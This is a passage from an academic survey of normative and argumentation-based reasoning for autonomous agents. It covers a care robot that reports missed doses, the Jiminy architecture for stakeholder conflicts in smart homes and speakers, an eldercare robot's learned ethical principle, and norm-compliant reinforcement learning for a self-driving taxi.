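The regress ends if some people are willing to sanction others even when it leaves them worse off. For example, a respondent who refuses a 20% offer in the Ultimatum Game gives up that money to deprive the proposer of the other 80%. The Hadza often refused such offers and the Machiguenga almost never did, so a designer can't count on people everywhere to sanction, but can program a machine to do so however much it loses by doing so. One could also write a single norm requiring anyone who sees a breach of any norm, including this one, to sanction it. That removes the need for an endless list of norms, but a breach that nobody sees still goes unpunished.

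All the later duties depend on the first ascription. If the doctor cancelled the order, this undercuts s1, and the arguments built on it fail too, so the nurse has done nothing wrong, the robot has nothing to remind her of, and the manager need not act. If instead the nurse has an excuse, such as a cardiac arrest in the next room that called her away, she still had the duty and still missed the dose. The emergency undercuts s3, and therefore s4, but not s1.

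A director who wants to sanction the manager must therefore know both that the manager did nothing and whether the nurse had an excuse. The manager may know of an excuse that the director does not. Mistakes accumulate along such a chain. If an agent is right about each of three steps 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it is right about all three only 73% of the time.

A care robot is unlikely to be able to punish a nurse, but it may have to report her. ETHICAA, a French research project on ethical autonomous agents, modelled a similar choice in *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017). A patient eats sweets that endanger his health and asks a monitoring agent not to tell his physician. The agent has a duty to tell the physician when the patient endangers his health, and its makers have also given it a desire for the physician to know. It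 always values honesty, but it values privacy only when the patient is not endangering himself.

In the stable extension that Boissier and colleagues report, the agent tells the physician and does not promise the patient secrecy. The extension contains the argument from the agent's desire but not the one from its duty, so the agent justifies telling the physician by saying it was designed to do so. A nurse who asks why the robot reported her could fairly reply that the robot's design does not settle whether it should have reported her. If the patient is not eating sweets, there are three stable extensions. The agent may promise secrecy and keep the promise, tell the physician without having promised anything, or do neither.

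### Judging what someone did

ETHICAA also produced a model of judgement. Agents need to evaluate one another's conduct, for example to decide whom to work with or whom to punish, as Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue. Their model has four parts:

- *Awareness* turns the situation into beliefs and desires.
- *Evaluation* finds the actions that the agent wants to perform and those that it can perform.
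- *Goodness* applies values and moral rules, such as that lying is immoral, to find the moral actions.
- *Rightness* applies ethical principles, ranked by importance, to choose among the actions that the other parts have identified.

Boissier and colleagues illustrate the last part with a case from the philosopher Benjamin Constant. A fugitive is hiding in someone's house, and a man who wants to kill him comes to the door and asks where he is. The householder wants to avoid trouble and has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie. The principles, from most to least important, are to satisfy the doctrine of double effect, to avoid what a moral rule forbids, and to do what is possible and supported by a moral rule or a desire.

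| Action | Double effect | Avoid what a rule forbids | Do what a rule or desire favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | yes | no | yes |
| Lie | no | no | yes |
| Refuse to answer | yes | yes | yes |

Refusing to answer satisfies all three principles, so it is the right action. But if the householder could not refuse, then under the model, the householder should tell the killer the truth, because that satisfies the highest principle and lying does not. This is hard to accept because the doctrine requires a serious reason for allowing a bad effect, and avoiding trouble is not a serious reason for allowing a murder. An agent that used this table to judge others would condemn a householder who saved the fugitive by lying.

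Because the parts are separate, an agent can replace some of its own with another agent's. It can apply its own moral rules to what the other agent believed, or it can ask whether the other agent lived up to its own principles. Bonnet (2016), in *Architectures for Ethical Autonomous Agents*, distinguishes three ways of judging others. In the constructed case, suppose that the nurse never gave the drug:

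- *Blind judgement* considers only her behaviour. The robot believes that the dose was due and that nurses must give doses that are due, so she acted wrongly.
- *Partially informed judgement* also considers her beliefs and desires. If she thought that a colleague had already given the drug, a second dose would have seemed dangerous to her, and she was right not to give it.
- *Fully informed judgement* compares her behaviour with the role she should play. If nurses on this ward must put a dying patient's comfort before punctual doses, and she was sitting with one, she did what her role required.

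Partially informed judgement is the fairest of these to someone who had the wrong information, but it is too lenient if she forgot. At five past eight, she did not believe that any dose was due, so by her own beliefs she had nothing to do. Her mistake was losing track of the time, but the model is used to assess actions in light of beliefs, not how carefully someone forms and keeps those beliefs. Bonnet raises this issue when he asks, as an open question, whether there is an ethics of situation assessment.

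Boissier and colleagues summarize a psychological account of blame that looks more closely at what the person was thinking. People first notice that someone has violated a norm. They then ask whether the person caused the violation, whether it was intentional, and if so, what the reasons were. Selfish reasons increase the blame, while self-defence or the greater good reduces it. The nurse did not miss the dose intentionally, so a judge does not need to ask about her reasons, but still needs to ask whether she could have prevented the lapse, for instance by setting an alarm.

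A single lapse is also weak evidence of how reliable she is. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use such judgements to form an image of how ethically others behave, and this image guides their cooperation. *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique* (Cointe, 2017) defines another agent's behaviour as the set of actions it has performed over a period, and sorts them into those that conform to the judge's ethics and those that do not. A forgotten dose is not an action anyone performed, so it would appear in neither set. The designer would have to treat failing to give a drug as an action, and would need to know the nurse's duties to decide which of the many things she did not do should count.

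### Whether others can know what someone owes

Ascription, derivation and judgement all assume that the robot can find out what the nurse has to do. This is reasonable in the constructed case, because her duty comes from a written order and the ward's rules, and the robot can read both. At five past eight, it knows her duty better than she does. The assumption is also reasonable for much of traffic law, since an oncoming driver's obligations mostly depend on signs and markings that everyone can see.

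Duties that arise from private exchanges are harder for the robot to know about. The nurse may have promised the patient to wait until his daughter leaves, or the doctor may have changed the order by telephone. In Bringsjord and colleagues' calculus, if one agent tells another something, the listener comes to believe that the speaker believes it. This helps the robot only if people sincerely tell it what they have agreed. Excuses are even harder to know about, because they often depend on what someone knew at the time.

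Even public duties can be difficult to determine when agents are built on language models. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) compare such agents with those that multi-agent systems researchers have been designing for decades. Older designs often state an agent's beliefs, goals and commitments explicitly, and their message formats distinguish a request from a promise. Dignum and Dignum find that in the newer systems, norms and roles are "not modeled" and reasoning about other agents' beliefs and goals is "very rudimentary". Observers have to infer such an agent's intentions from its behaviour.

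In one of their examples, an agent has to arrange a meeting with someone who turns out to be unavailable, so it books a meeting with somebody else. Its user thought it had a duty to arrange a meeting with that particular person, but it behaved as if any meeting would do. Past behaviour is also an unreliable guide. In another example, an agent books sensible flights to one conference, but for the next it chooses a return flight on the morning of the last day because the flight is on sale. A second agent that estimates *p* from the first booking will be too confident about the next one.

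Explicit message formats would help with duties that agents create by communicating. If one agent sends another a message defined as a promise to deliver a file by noon, any agent that can read the message can tell what the sender owes. Dignum and Dignum propose starting with a traditional agent that uses a language model for particular parts of its work and checks the results. The agent's commitments would then be on record even if nobody could inspect the language model. The record would be a safer basis for ascribing duties than for assigning blame, because it would not show whether an exception applied or why the agent broke a promise.

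How certain the robot needs to be also depends on what it does next. A needless reminder takes a few seconds of the nurse's time, while an unjustified report could damage her career. At five past eight, the robot can tell her that the chart lists a dose for eight o'clock and ask whether it is still due. If she has forgotten, the question reminds her. If the doctor cancelled the order at half past seven, she can say so, and the robot has nothing to report.

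## Reaching a decision when stakeholders' norms differ

The user of a home device, its maker and the law each supply norms for it, and these norms can require different things. There is often no single authority to decide between them, as there is on a hospital ward, where a doctor's order settles whether a nurse must give a drug.

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, give the example of a smart home that monitors the air and has cameras. It detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and call the police.

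The house could let its stakeholders vote, but the result would depend on who counts as a separate stakeholder. The family, the maker and the law would have three votes, but the parents and the child disagree, so they might need one each. The family and the maker could also outvote the law whenever they agreed. If the law always ranked first, the house would report every offence, and few people would buy it.

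Liao and colleagues reject both methods. In their architecture, named after Jiminy Cricket, an "avatar" represents each stakeholder's norms. If all stakeholders consider the same available action ethical, the system takes it. Otherwise, it builds arguments from the norms and looks for a set of arguments that it can accept together. The 2019 version chooses between such sets by ranking values. The 2023 journal version drops this ranking and proceeds in three steps.

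### The smart home

The 2019 paper gives the following norms, each with the values behind it.

- *Family.* n1 (health): a child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly. n2 (responsibility): if a child behaves badly, tell the parents. n3 (autonomy): if a child behaves badly and the parents know, do not call the police.
- *Maker.* n4 (service to customers): do good to customers. n5 (legality): obey the law. n6 (privacy): to do good to customers, do not report them to the police unless the law requires it.
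- *Law.* n7 (health, legality): a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally. n8 (legality): if someone acts illegally, call the police.

The child adds the claim that n7 does not apply to medical use. Together with the house's observations, this claim yields five arguments.

| Argument | From | Content | Values | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | The child is behaving badly, so the parents should know, so the house should not call the police | health, responsibility, autonomy | B |
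| B | Law | The child is acting illegally, so the house should call the police | health, legality | A, C |
| C | Maker | The house should do good to its customers, so it should not call the police | service, privacy | B |
| D | Child | The marijuana is medical, so n7 does not apply | none | B |
| E | Observation | The marijuana is recreational | none | D |

A, B and C are practical arguments, while D and E are epistemic and have no values. B rebuts A and C, and both rebut B. D undercuts B, and E undermines D by denying its premise.

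Nothing attacks E, so every complete extension contains E and excludes D. The remaining conflict is between B on one side and A and C on the other, which gives two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The grounded extension is {E}, which contains no advice about the police.

Without E, nothing would attack D, so D would defeat B and the only preferred extension would be {A, C, D}. The house would not call the police, however anyone ranked legality against the other values. The decision therefore depends largely on whether a camera can distinguish medical from recreational use. No argument in this framework attacks E, but a designer could let the child argue that a camera cannot see a prescription. This argument would defeat E and reinstate D, so the house would not call the police.

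The five arguments also obscure the fact that the parties disagree only about the police. The part of A that ends with telling the parents conflicts with none of the other arguments. If it were a separate argument, it would belong to both extensions, so doing nothing is not really an option.

### From ranking values to ranking sets of values

To choose between the extensions, Liao and colleagues collect the values of all the practical arguments in each. {B, E} has the set {legality, health}, and {A, C, E} has {responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service, health}. They assume this order:

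legality > responsibility > privacy > autonomy > service > health

An order on single values does not yet say which set of values is better. For that, one needs a lifting principle, a rule that extends an order on items to an order on sets of items. The paper uses the democratic and elitist comparisons, which Yu and Lu apply to sets of principles, but states them so that two sets can tie. For sets V and W:

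- *Democratic*: V is at least as good as W if, for every value in W, some value in V is at least as good.
- *Elitist*: V is at least as good as W if W contains some value that no value in V ranks below.

When the order ranks every pair of values, as here, the democratic rule compares the best value in each extension. The best value in {B, E} is legality, which ranks above responsibility, the best value in {A, C, E}. {B, E} therefore wins, and the house calls the police. The elitist rule compares the worst values. The worst value in both extensions is health, so they tie, and the house still has to choose between them.

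*Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) points out an error in a proof about the elitist rule in the ASPIC+ paper and recommends an earlier, strict definition of the rule. The strict version also gives a tie here, because neither set contains a value lower than every value in the other.

With a different order of values, the two rules can give opposite verdicts. Suppose responsibility ranks first, service last, and the other values anywhere in between. The democratic rule then favours {A, C, E} because that set contains responsibility, while the elitist rule favours {B, E} because that set does not contain service. Even if the stakeholders agreed on every norm, every fact and the order of values, whether the police come for the teenager would still depend on the choice of lifting principle. None of the stakeholders supplied that principle, and the paper gives no argument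 for either one.

Like weakest-link comparison, the elitist rule suits arguments about facts. But the sets in the smart home contain goods that an extension promotes, and promoting one more good should not count against an extension. Under the elitist rule it can, because {legality} beats {legality, health}. The rule therefore ranks upholding the law and protecting a child's health below only upholding the law.

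This makes the result sensitive to labels. With the five arguments above, removing "health" from n1 makes the elitist rule favour leaving the police out, and removing it from n7 makes the rule favour calling them. The democratic rule is similarly sensitive to labels for the highest-ranked values. The maker's norm n6 mentions what the law requires, so the maker could reasonably label it with legality as well as privacy. Both sets would then contain legality, and the democratic rule would also produce a tie. A stakeholder who knows the rule and labels its own norms therefore has an incentive to choose labels that favour the outcome it wants.

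Social choice theory, which studies how to combine preferences, has a result that seems to limit all such rules. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) presents a theorem by Kannai and Peleg about ranking all the non-empty sets of six or more items. No such ranking can satisfy both of these conditions:

- Adding an item better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
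- If one set is better than another, adding the same new item to both does not reverse their order.

The theorem matters little here, even though the smart home has exactly six values. It concerns sets of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, so a bad outcome makes a set worse. Promoting a value makes an extension better even if that value ranks last, so the first condition is the wrong requirement. A designer could instead find the highest value that belongs to only one of the two sets and prefer the set that contains it. Under that rule, promoting an extra value never counts against an extension. In the smart home, the rule selects the police call because legality outranks any number of lower values combined.

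The democratic rule has the same consequence. When legality ranks highest, any extension that promotes it beats every extension that does not. If only the law's norms carry the label "legality", the architecture then always puts the law first, which it was meant to avoid.

### Three steps without a fixed ranking

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, use no fixed order of values or stakeholders, since there may be no agreement on one. They compare the stakeholders to countries in international law, none of which ranks above the others. Their example is a smart speaker that records what people say and detects signs of a grave danger to society. The three parties have these norms:

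- *Law.* A manufacturer's device should comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
- *Users.* A device that collects data should protect privacy. A device that finds a threat should report it.
- *Maker.* A device that finds a threat should collect data without permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

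The example also specifies which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law and with collecting data. It also counts against reporting the threat, where "counts against" means that the attack goes one way only. Collecting data conflicts with the GDPR and counts against complying with the law.

At first, each party considers only its own norms. The law's argument is for compliance, and the maker's is for collecting data. The users have arguments for privacy and for reporting, but the privacy argument defeats the other, so they favor privacy. Each party now disagrees with the other two, which the paper calls a moral dilemma, and Jiminy takes up to three steps to resolve it.

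| Step | What changes | Obligations in each preferred extension |
|---|---|---|
| Let the arguments interact | Attacks between the parties' arguments | {collect, report} or {privacy} |
| Combine the norms | New arguments that use several parties' norms | {law, report, GDPR}, {collect, report} or {privacy, GDPR} |
| Apply rules of precedence | Some attacks disappear or change direction | {law, report, GDPR} |

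The first step removes the argument for complying with the law altogether. The argument for collecting data attacks it, and the only argument that defends it against this attack is the one for privacy, which also conflicts with legal compliance. The printed list of attacks omits the attack from privacy on collecting data, but the extensions require it. The first step also brings back the users' argument for reporting, because the maker's argument defeats the one for privacy.

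In the second step, the maker's norm that registration counts as doing business triggers the law's norm about the GDPR, which creates an argument neither party could build alone. This argument attacks the one for collecting data, which makes compliance with the law defensible again, but there are now three extensions instead of two. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that combining the norms makes this case worse, and they also give a variant in which it helps. If the law permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy, instead of requiring them to comply with the GDPR, the combined argument ends in a permission. Permissions take priority over obligations in their system, so this one defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. This leaves one extension, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

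The third step uses Jiminy's own norms. If a device collects data, the law takes precedence over the maker. If there is a threat, the law takes precedence over the users; otherwise, the users take precedence over the law. The speaker has found a threat, so the law's argument for compliance defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. The speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat.

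The GDPR argument would win here even if a rule put the maker above the law. Under the definition, one argument wins over another if, leaving aside the parties they share, each party behind the first outranks each party behind the second. The GDPR argument uses norms of the maker and the law, while the argument for collecting data uses only the maker's. Leaving aside the maker, the second argument has no party for the law to outrank, so the condition is met automatically. A party can therefore lose to an argument built partly from its own norms, whatever its rank.

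If the speaker instead establishes that there is no threat, nobody has an argument for reporting or for collecting data. The users then outrank the law, and the speaker protects their privacy and complies with the GDPR. Detecting a threat therefore both triggers the duty to report and removes the users' precedence. Liao and colleagues treat the existence of a threat as a plain fact to keep the example short, but they note that people can dispute whether something legally constitutes a threat, and their definitions allow for such disputes. Jiminy settles these disputes before it applies any precedence, so a party cannot win one by relying on the higher rank that winning would give it.

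It is also strange that the speaker complies with a data protection law yet, in the paper's words, "refuses to protect the user's privacy". This happens because the example treats privacy as contrary to obeying the law but not to obeying the GDPR. All the stakeholders share this list of conflicts, and none can contest it in an argument.

The 2023 version also no longer lets an obligation trigger another norm, so the parents' argument A would have to stop at "tell the parents". The norm against calling the police would apply only once the parents actually knew. A house that follows these rules should therefore tell the parents first and then reconsider, which seems sensible.

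Jiminy does not have to take every step. For a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest taking as many steps as time allows. In sensitive applications, the stakeholders might prefer to stop at the first step that resolves the dilemma, so that Jiminy ranks the stakeholders only if necessary. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) combines this procedure with an agent that learns from rewards.

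### Choosing a whole set of norms

Jiminy accepts each party's norms and settles their conflicts case by case. The parties could instead choose common norms beforehand. In *Dialogues on Moral Theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018), agents propose "moral theories", each a set of rules and a ranking of those rules. Grounded semantics determines what follows from a theory, and each agent derives a utility from the rules or conclusions that survive. A choice function then selects one of the proposals, and the agents can make new ones until nobody has anything to add.

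In their example, a high earner, a tax evader and a low earner discuss tax policy.

| Theory | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0: current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| T1: slightly higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, severe punishment for evasion | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| T2: the same taxes and subsidies, but shorter prison terms for tax fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
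| T3: an amnesty for tax evaders | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Maximizing total utility selects T1. The maximin rule, which the philosopher John Rawls defended, maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off, and it selects T2. Governatori and colleagues report that the Pareto criterion selects T3. But they define a theory as Pareto optimal if no alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and T1, T2 and T3 all meet this condition. T3 is the only one of the three that leaves nobody worse off than T0. Requiring this gives everyone, including the tax evader, a veto over changes to the current rules.

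In their framework, choosing impartially means drawing one of the theories at random, each with equal probability. They relate this to Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing who one will be. But the draw is impartial between proposals, not people, so an agent who submits ten slightly different amnesties has ten chances of getting one. Someone who really did not know which of the three people she would be, and wanted the highest expected utility, would choose T1.

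The framework is meant to find the best theory that anyone proposes. If each round includes the current theory among the candidates, it does so for the total and for maximin, because a theory that loses a round cannot be better than the eventual winner. The paper states the same result for the Pareto criterion, but there it is false. Suppose the agents choose T2 in the first round, as the criterion allows. In the next round someone proposes a smaller amnesty with utilities 3, 2 and 1. Neither this nor T2 is better for everyone, so the agents may choose the smaller amnesty and stop there. Yet T3, which they passed over, gives the tax evader more than the smaller amnesty does and the others just as much.

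These criteria are explicit, so people can argue about whether the worst off should come first. The lifting principles in the smart home are harder to discuss this way. But the criteria need a utility for each party, and for the total and maximin these utilities must be comparable between parties. Such comparisons make sense for three taxpayers. In the smart home, though, one party is the law, which has norms but no welfare. Before applying maximin, a designer would have to replace the law with the people it protects, including the teenager.

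### Whether the parties have agreed

Liao and colleagues describe the winning extension in the smart home as the one with the "maximal extent of agreement over a set of values". A simple count can measure how far this is from agreement between the parties. In *Disagree and Commit*, Kampik and Nieves (2025) define a party's satisfaction with a decision as the share of issues on which the decision matches what the party wanted. An option's score is the lowest, mean or median satisfaction among the parties, and the group's degree of agreement is the highest score that any option achieves.

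In one example, three managers consider three projects. The first manager wants all of them, the second wants only the second and third projects, and the last wants none. If the second and third projects are chosen, the managers' satisfaction scores are 2/3, 1 and 1/3 respectively, with a mean of 2/3. No choice of projects raises the lowest score above 1/3, so the managers should not rely much on one another's support.

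In the smart home, the stakeholders disagree only about whether to call the police. The family and the manufacturer are against it, while the law is for it.

| Decision | Family | Maker | Law | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the police | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Do not call them | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

The democratic rule picks the decision with less agreement, whether agreement is measured by the mean or the median. This doesn't make calling the police wrong, since on a single issue both measures reproduce the majority vote, which Liao and colleagues had reasons to avoid. But "agreement" is a misleading name for what the rule maximizes.

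Kampik and Nieves are interested in partial agreement because people often commit to decisions they would not have chosen. A manager who loses the argument can promise to support the outcome. An avatar can't make such a promise on a family's behalf unless the family has authorized it to. Stakeholders in Jiminy supply norms in advance, and the system combines them in ways the stakeholders may never have considered. For example, the speaker's maker supplied the norm that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and Jiminy used it against the maker's own wish to collect data.

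In *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, Pardo, van der Torre and Yu recognize this as a weakness and propose a "Dialogue Jiminy" in which the avatars try to persuade one another. An avatar could make or retract a claim, ask for reasons or concede a point, and each stakeholder could choose its avatar's strategy. Language models would translate the stakeholders' informal norms into rules and the debate into plain language. In *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents with different objectives already negotiate the requirements for a piece of software, and grounded and preferred semantics determine which proposals are accepted. Dialogue would give stakeholders more influence over how a system uses their norms, but an avatar's concession would still be a prediction of what its stakeholder would concede.

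The parties also do not choose how a deadlock is broken. The 2019 version takes the order of values as given, and this order is meant to come from certification authorities, or from users when little can go wrong. The 2023 version takes the rules of precedence as given. Whoever sets the order or the rules decides the hard cases, and neither version resolves the moral and political question of who should be allowed to set them.

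Nobody can consult a family, a company and a legislature each time a camera detects smoke, but before turning the system on, an installer could show the family the marijuana case and the verdict it gets under the proposed order of values and lifting principle. Parents who learn that the house would call the police could object, change the settings where the law allows it, or decide not to have cameras in their children's rooms.

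## Giving reasons for the decisions of a learned system

An avatar in Jiminy builds its arguments from norms that somebody has written down. A system that learns from examples, or by trial and error, may contain no norms. For example, a taxi that learns by trial and error may learn only a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. The taxi may drive past a waiting customer to a car park because of the numbers in this table, but the table contains no premise that the customer could accept or dispute. To get arguments, a designer has to extract them from what the system has learned or impose them while it learns.

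### An eldercare robot that learns from ethicists

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson developed the Value Driven Agent, a robot that assists an elderly person. As Liao and colleagues describe it, the robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medicine, engage the patient if they have been immobile, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and wait for a task. Its seven duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimize harm to the patient, maximize good to the patient, minimize non-interaction, respect autonomy, and prevent persistent immobility.

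Each action has a duty satisfaction vector, a list of seven scores that show how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. A score of 2 means the action satisfies the duty a lot, 1 somewhat, and 0 not at all, while −1 means it violates the duty somewhat and −2 a lot. The scores depend on the situation, which the robot records as ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, which the Andersons derived from an ethicist's examples, turns these perceptions into scores.

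To compare two actions, the robot subtracts the second action's scores from the first's, which gives seven differences. It then checks these against a principle made up of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for every difference. The first action is ethically preferable if the differences meet all the minimums of at least one clause.

The clauses come from GenEth, a program that learns from pairs of actions on which ethicists agree. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. GenEth starts with minimums so low that every pair meets them. It then raises some until no clause accepts a pair in the wrong order, while every pair in the right order still satisfies at least one clause. The resulting principle agrees with every judgement in the training cases and may also cover pairs that the ethicists never considered.

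Suppose the patient's medicine is due, he has refused it after the robot's reminder, and the battery is full. The actions then have these scores, and all of them score 0 on non-interaction and immobility.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
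| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principle has ten clauses, *u*1 to *u*10. Under clause *u*7, one action is preferable to another if it does at least one degree better at avoiding harm and is at most one degree worse on commitments, at most two degrees worse on good, and no worse on immobility. The clause sets no limit on the other three duties. Warning does two degrees better than charging at avoiding harm and equally well on commitments, good and immobility, so it is preferable under *u*7.

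### From comparisons to arguments

Liao and colleagues translate these comparisons into assumption-based argumentation. For each action that satisfies at least one duty, the robot assumes that the action's consequences are acceptable. If *v*(warn) stands for this assumption about warning, its contrary is ¬*v*(warn). There are two kinds of rule:

- An *action rule* recommends an action if its consequences are acceptable, as in warn ← *v*(warn).
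- A *principle rule* rejects the consequences of one action because a clause prefers another, as in ¬*v*(charge) ← *u*7, *v*(warn).

Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty here, so they have no action rule. Among the other four actions, warning and notifying each rank above both charging and seeking a task under clause *u*7. Warning ranks above notifying under *u*5, and seeking a task ranks above charging under *u*4. This gives four arguments for actions and six that reject an action's consequences.

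No argument concludes ¬*v*(warn), so nothing attacks the argument for warning. The arguments that start from *v*(warn) defeat those for charging, notifying and seeking a task. There are no cycles, so every semantics gives the same extension, in which warning is the only accepted action.

The framework also explains why the robot rejects the alternatives. The robot does not charge its battery because an accepted argument, with *u*7 and the consequences of warning as premises, attacks the argument for charging. Liao and colleagues explain this in terms of duties, saying that avoiding harm to degree 1, even with some loss of autonomy, is preferable to staying ready to degree 1. Their wording leaves out the harm that charging also does here, which contributes to the difference that *u*7 uses.

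They say that warning is accepted because avoiding harm overrides the violations of autonomy and of the duty to do good. The extension shows only that no alternative is preferable. A patient who cares about his autonomy could learn more from the clauses. *u*7 allows any loss of autonomy for one degree less harm, and the robot warns him before calling the overseer only because *u*5 favours the action that respects his autonomy more.

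The method can also handle conflicting perceptions. If the robot's sensors report both a low battery and a full one, each report is an assumption that an argument can attack. In the example, a fault in the battery defeats the argument from "full" to "not low", so the robot concludes that the battery is low. The readiness score for charging then rises from 1 to 2, but warning is still preferable under *u*7.

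### When the learned principle goes in a circle

A *solution* is an action that comes first in some ordering of the robot's actions by the principle. Liao and colleagues prove that an action is a solution exactly when it is credulously justified in the argumentation framework. If there is only one solution, the framework has a single complete extension, and that action is accepted in it. The reason given for an action therefore comes from the same scores and clauses that select it.

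The proof assumes that the first action in an ordering is preferable to each action that attacks it, but a learned principle does not guarantee this. With a low battery, *u*4 makes seeking a task preferable to charging, while *u*9 makes charging preferable to seeking a task. The paper says that the rules are the same as with a full battery, but the second preference is new. It makes no difference in this case because warning is preferable to both actions.

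A longer circle causes more trouble. Take three hypothetical actions that each satisfy some other duty equally well and differ only in these scores:

| Action | Readiness | Good |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | −2 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | 2 | −1 |

Under clause *u*4, a gain of one degree of good justifies a loss of up to three degrees of readiness, so *a* is preferable to *b* and *b* to *c*. Under clause *u*9, a gain of three degrees of readiness justifies a loss of up to two degrees of good, so *c* is preferable to *a*. No clause supports the reverse of any of these preferences. If an ordering only requires each action to be preferable to the next, as in the paper's example, all three actions are solutions. But their arguments attack one another in a cycle, so no extension contains any of them.

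A sorting program would still rank one of these actions highest, depending on which pair it compared first. The argumentation framework's failure to choose is more useful to a designer, because it shows that the principle needs more of the ethicists' judgements.

The framework takes the scores and clauses as inputs, so its explanations can't cover why charging counts as harmful, which the decision tree determines, or why one degree of avoided harm should outweigh two degrees of good. Liao and colleagues leave it to future work to link the principle to the cases from which GenEth learned it. With that link, the robot could explain the trade-off by citing the ethicists' judgements, which a patient could then dispute.

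### Punishing violations during training

The Value Driven Agent learns from cases that people have already judged. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy, which assigns an action to each state. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. After moving to state *s*′ with reward *r*, the agent updates its estimate:

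Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

A designer can teach a reinforcement learning agent norms by punishing violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to determine which actions are violations. A simple list of forbidden actions is not enough because norms can have exceptions. For example, a car may not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if this is safe. To apply these rules, the prover also needs constitutive norms, such as that turning right counts as proceeding and that moving within a metre of another object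 counts as unsafe.

An earlier version of this system used the prover as a filter that removed forbidden actions before the agent chose. If every action was forbidden, it recommended those that violated the norms least. A filter guarantees that the agent never takes a forbidden action when a permitted one is available. But because it checks only the current state, permitted actions may lead the agent to a state where every action breaks a norm.

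In the 2022 version, the agent chooses freely during training and receives a punishment whenever the prover can derive that its action was forbidden. It keeps separate estimates for reward and punishment, so it can learn to avoid situations that lead to violations later. Neufeld tested this on a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earns points but violates a duty to be benevolent. Adding the estimates with weights produced the same policy as ranking compliance first, and the size of the punishment did not affect how well the approach worked. The word "provable" in the title applies only to the prover's verdict on each action, since there is no such proof for the learned policy.

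*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a technique from safe reinforcement learning to minimize penalties for norm violations. Its case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and time-dependent obligations.

### Advisors that argue about each norm

Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, replaces the theorem prover with avatars like Jiminy's. In his architecture, π-NoCCHIO, the avatars argue about whether a norm applies in the state that the agent has just reached. A component called the judge handles each norm separately:

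1. It collects the stakeholders' arguments that fit the facts, including an argument for the norm itself.
2. It computes the grounded extension.
3. If two arguments that attack each other leave the norm undecided, it uses a ranking of the stakeholders to remove one of the attacks.
4. It returns −1 if the norm is accepted and the agent has not complied, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives the sum of these signals. If the ranking does not settle whether a norm applies, the judge treats the norm as rejected, so the agent gets no penalty.

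Suppose a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. The law forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi, and the law's avatar replies that there is parking nearby. Nothing attacks the reply, so it defeats the exception and reinstates the norm. The taxi has violated the norm and receives −1.

The agent learns one table of expected rewards, Q<sub>R</sub>, and one of expected violations, Q<sub>V</sub>. It keeps the actions with the best Q<sub>V</sub>, then chooses from those the one with the highest Q<sub>R</sub>. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is standing at the roadside, the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour, and a car park is nearby.

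| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 | 80 | −1 |

The taxi drives to the car park at 50. If the agent had a single table that subtracted a penalty for each violation, it would stop on the road unless the penalty was at least 40. Alcaraz rejects such penalties because a large enough reward could always outweigh them.

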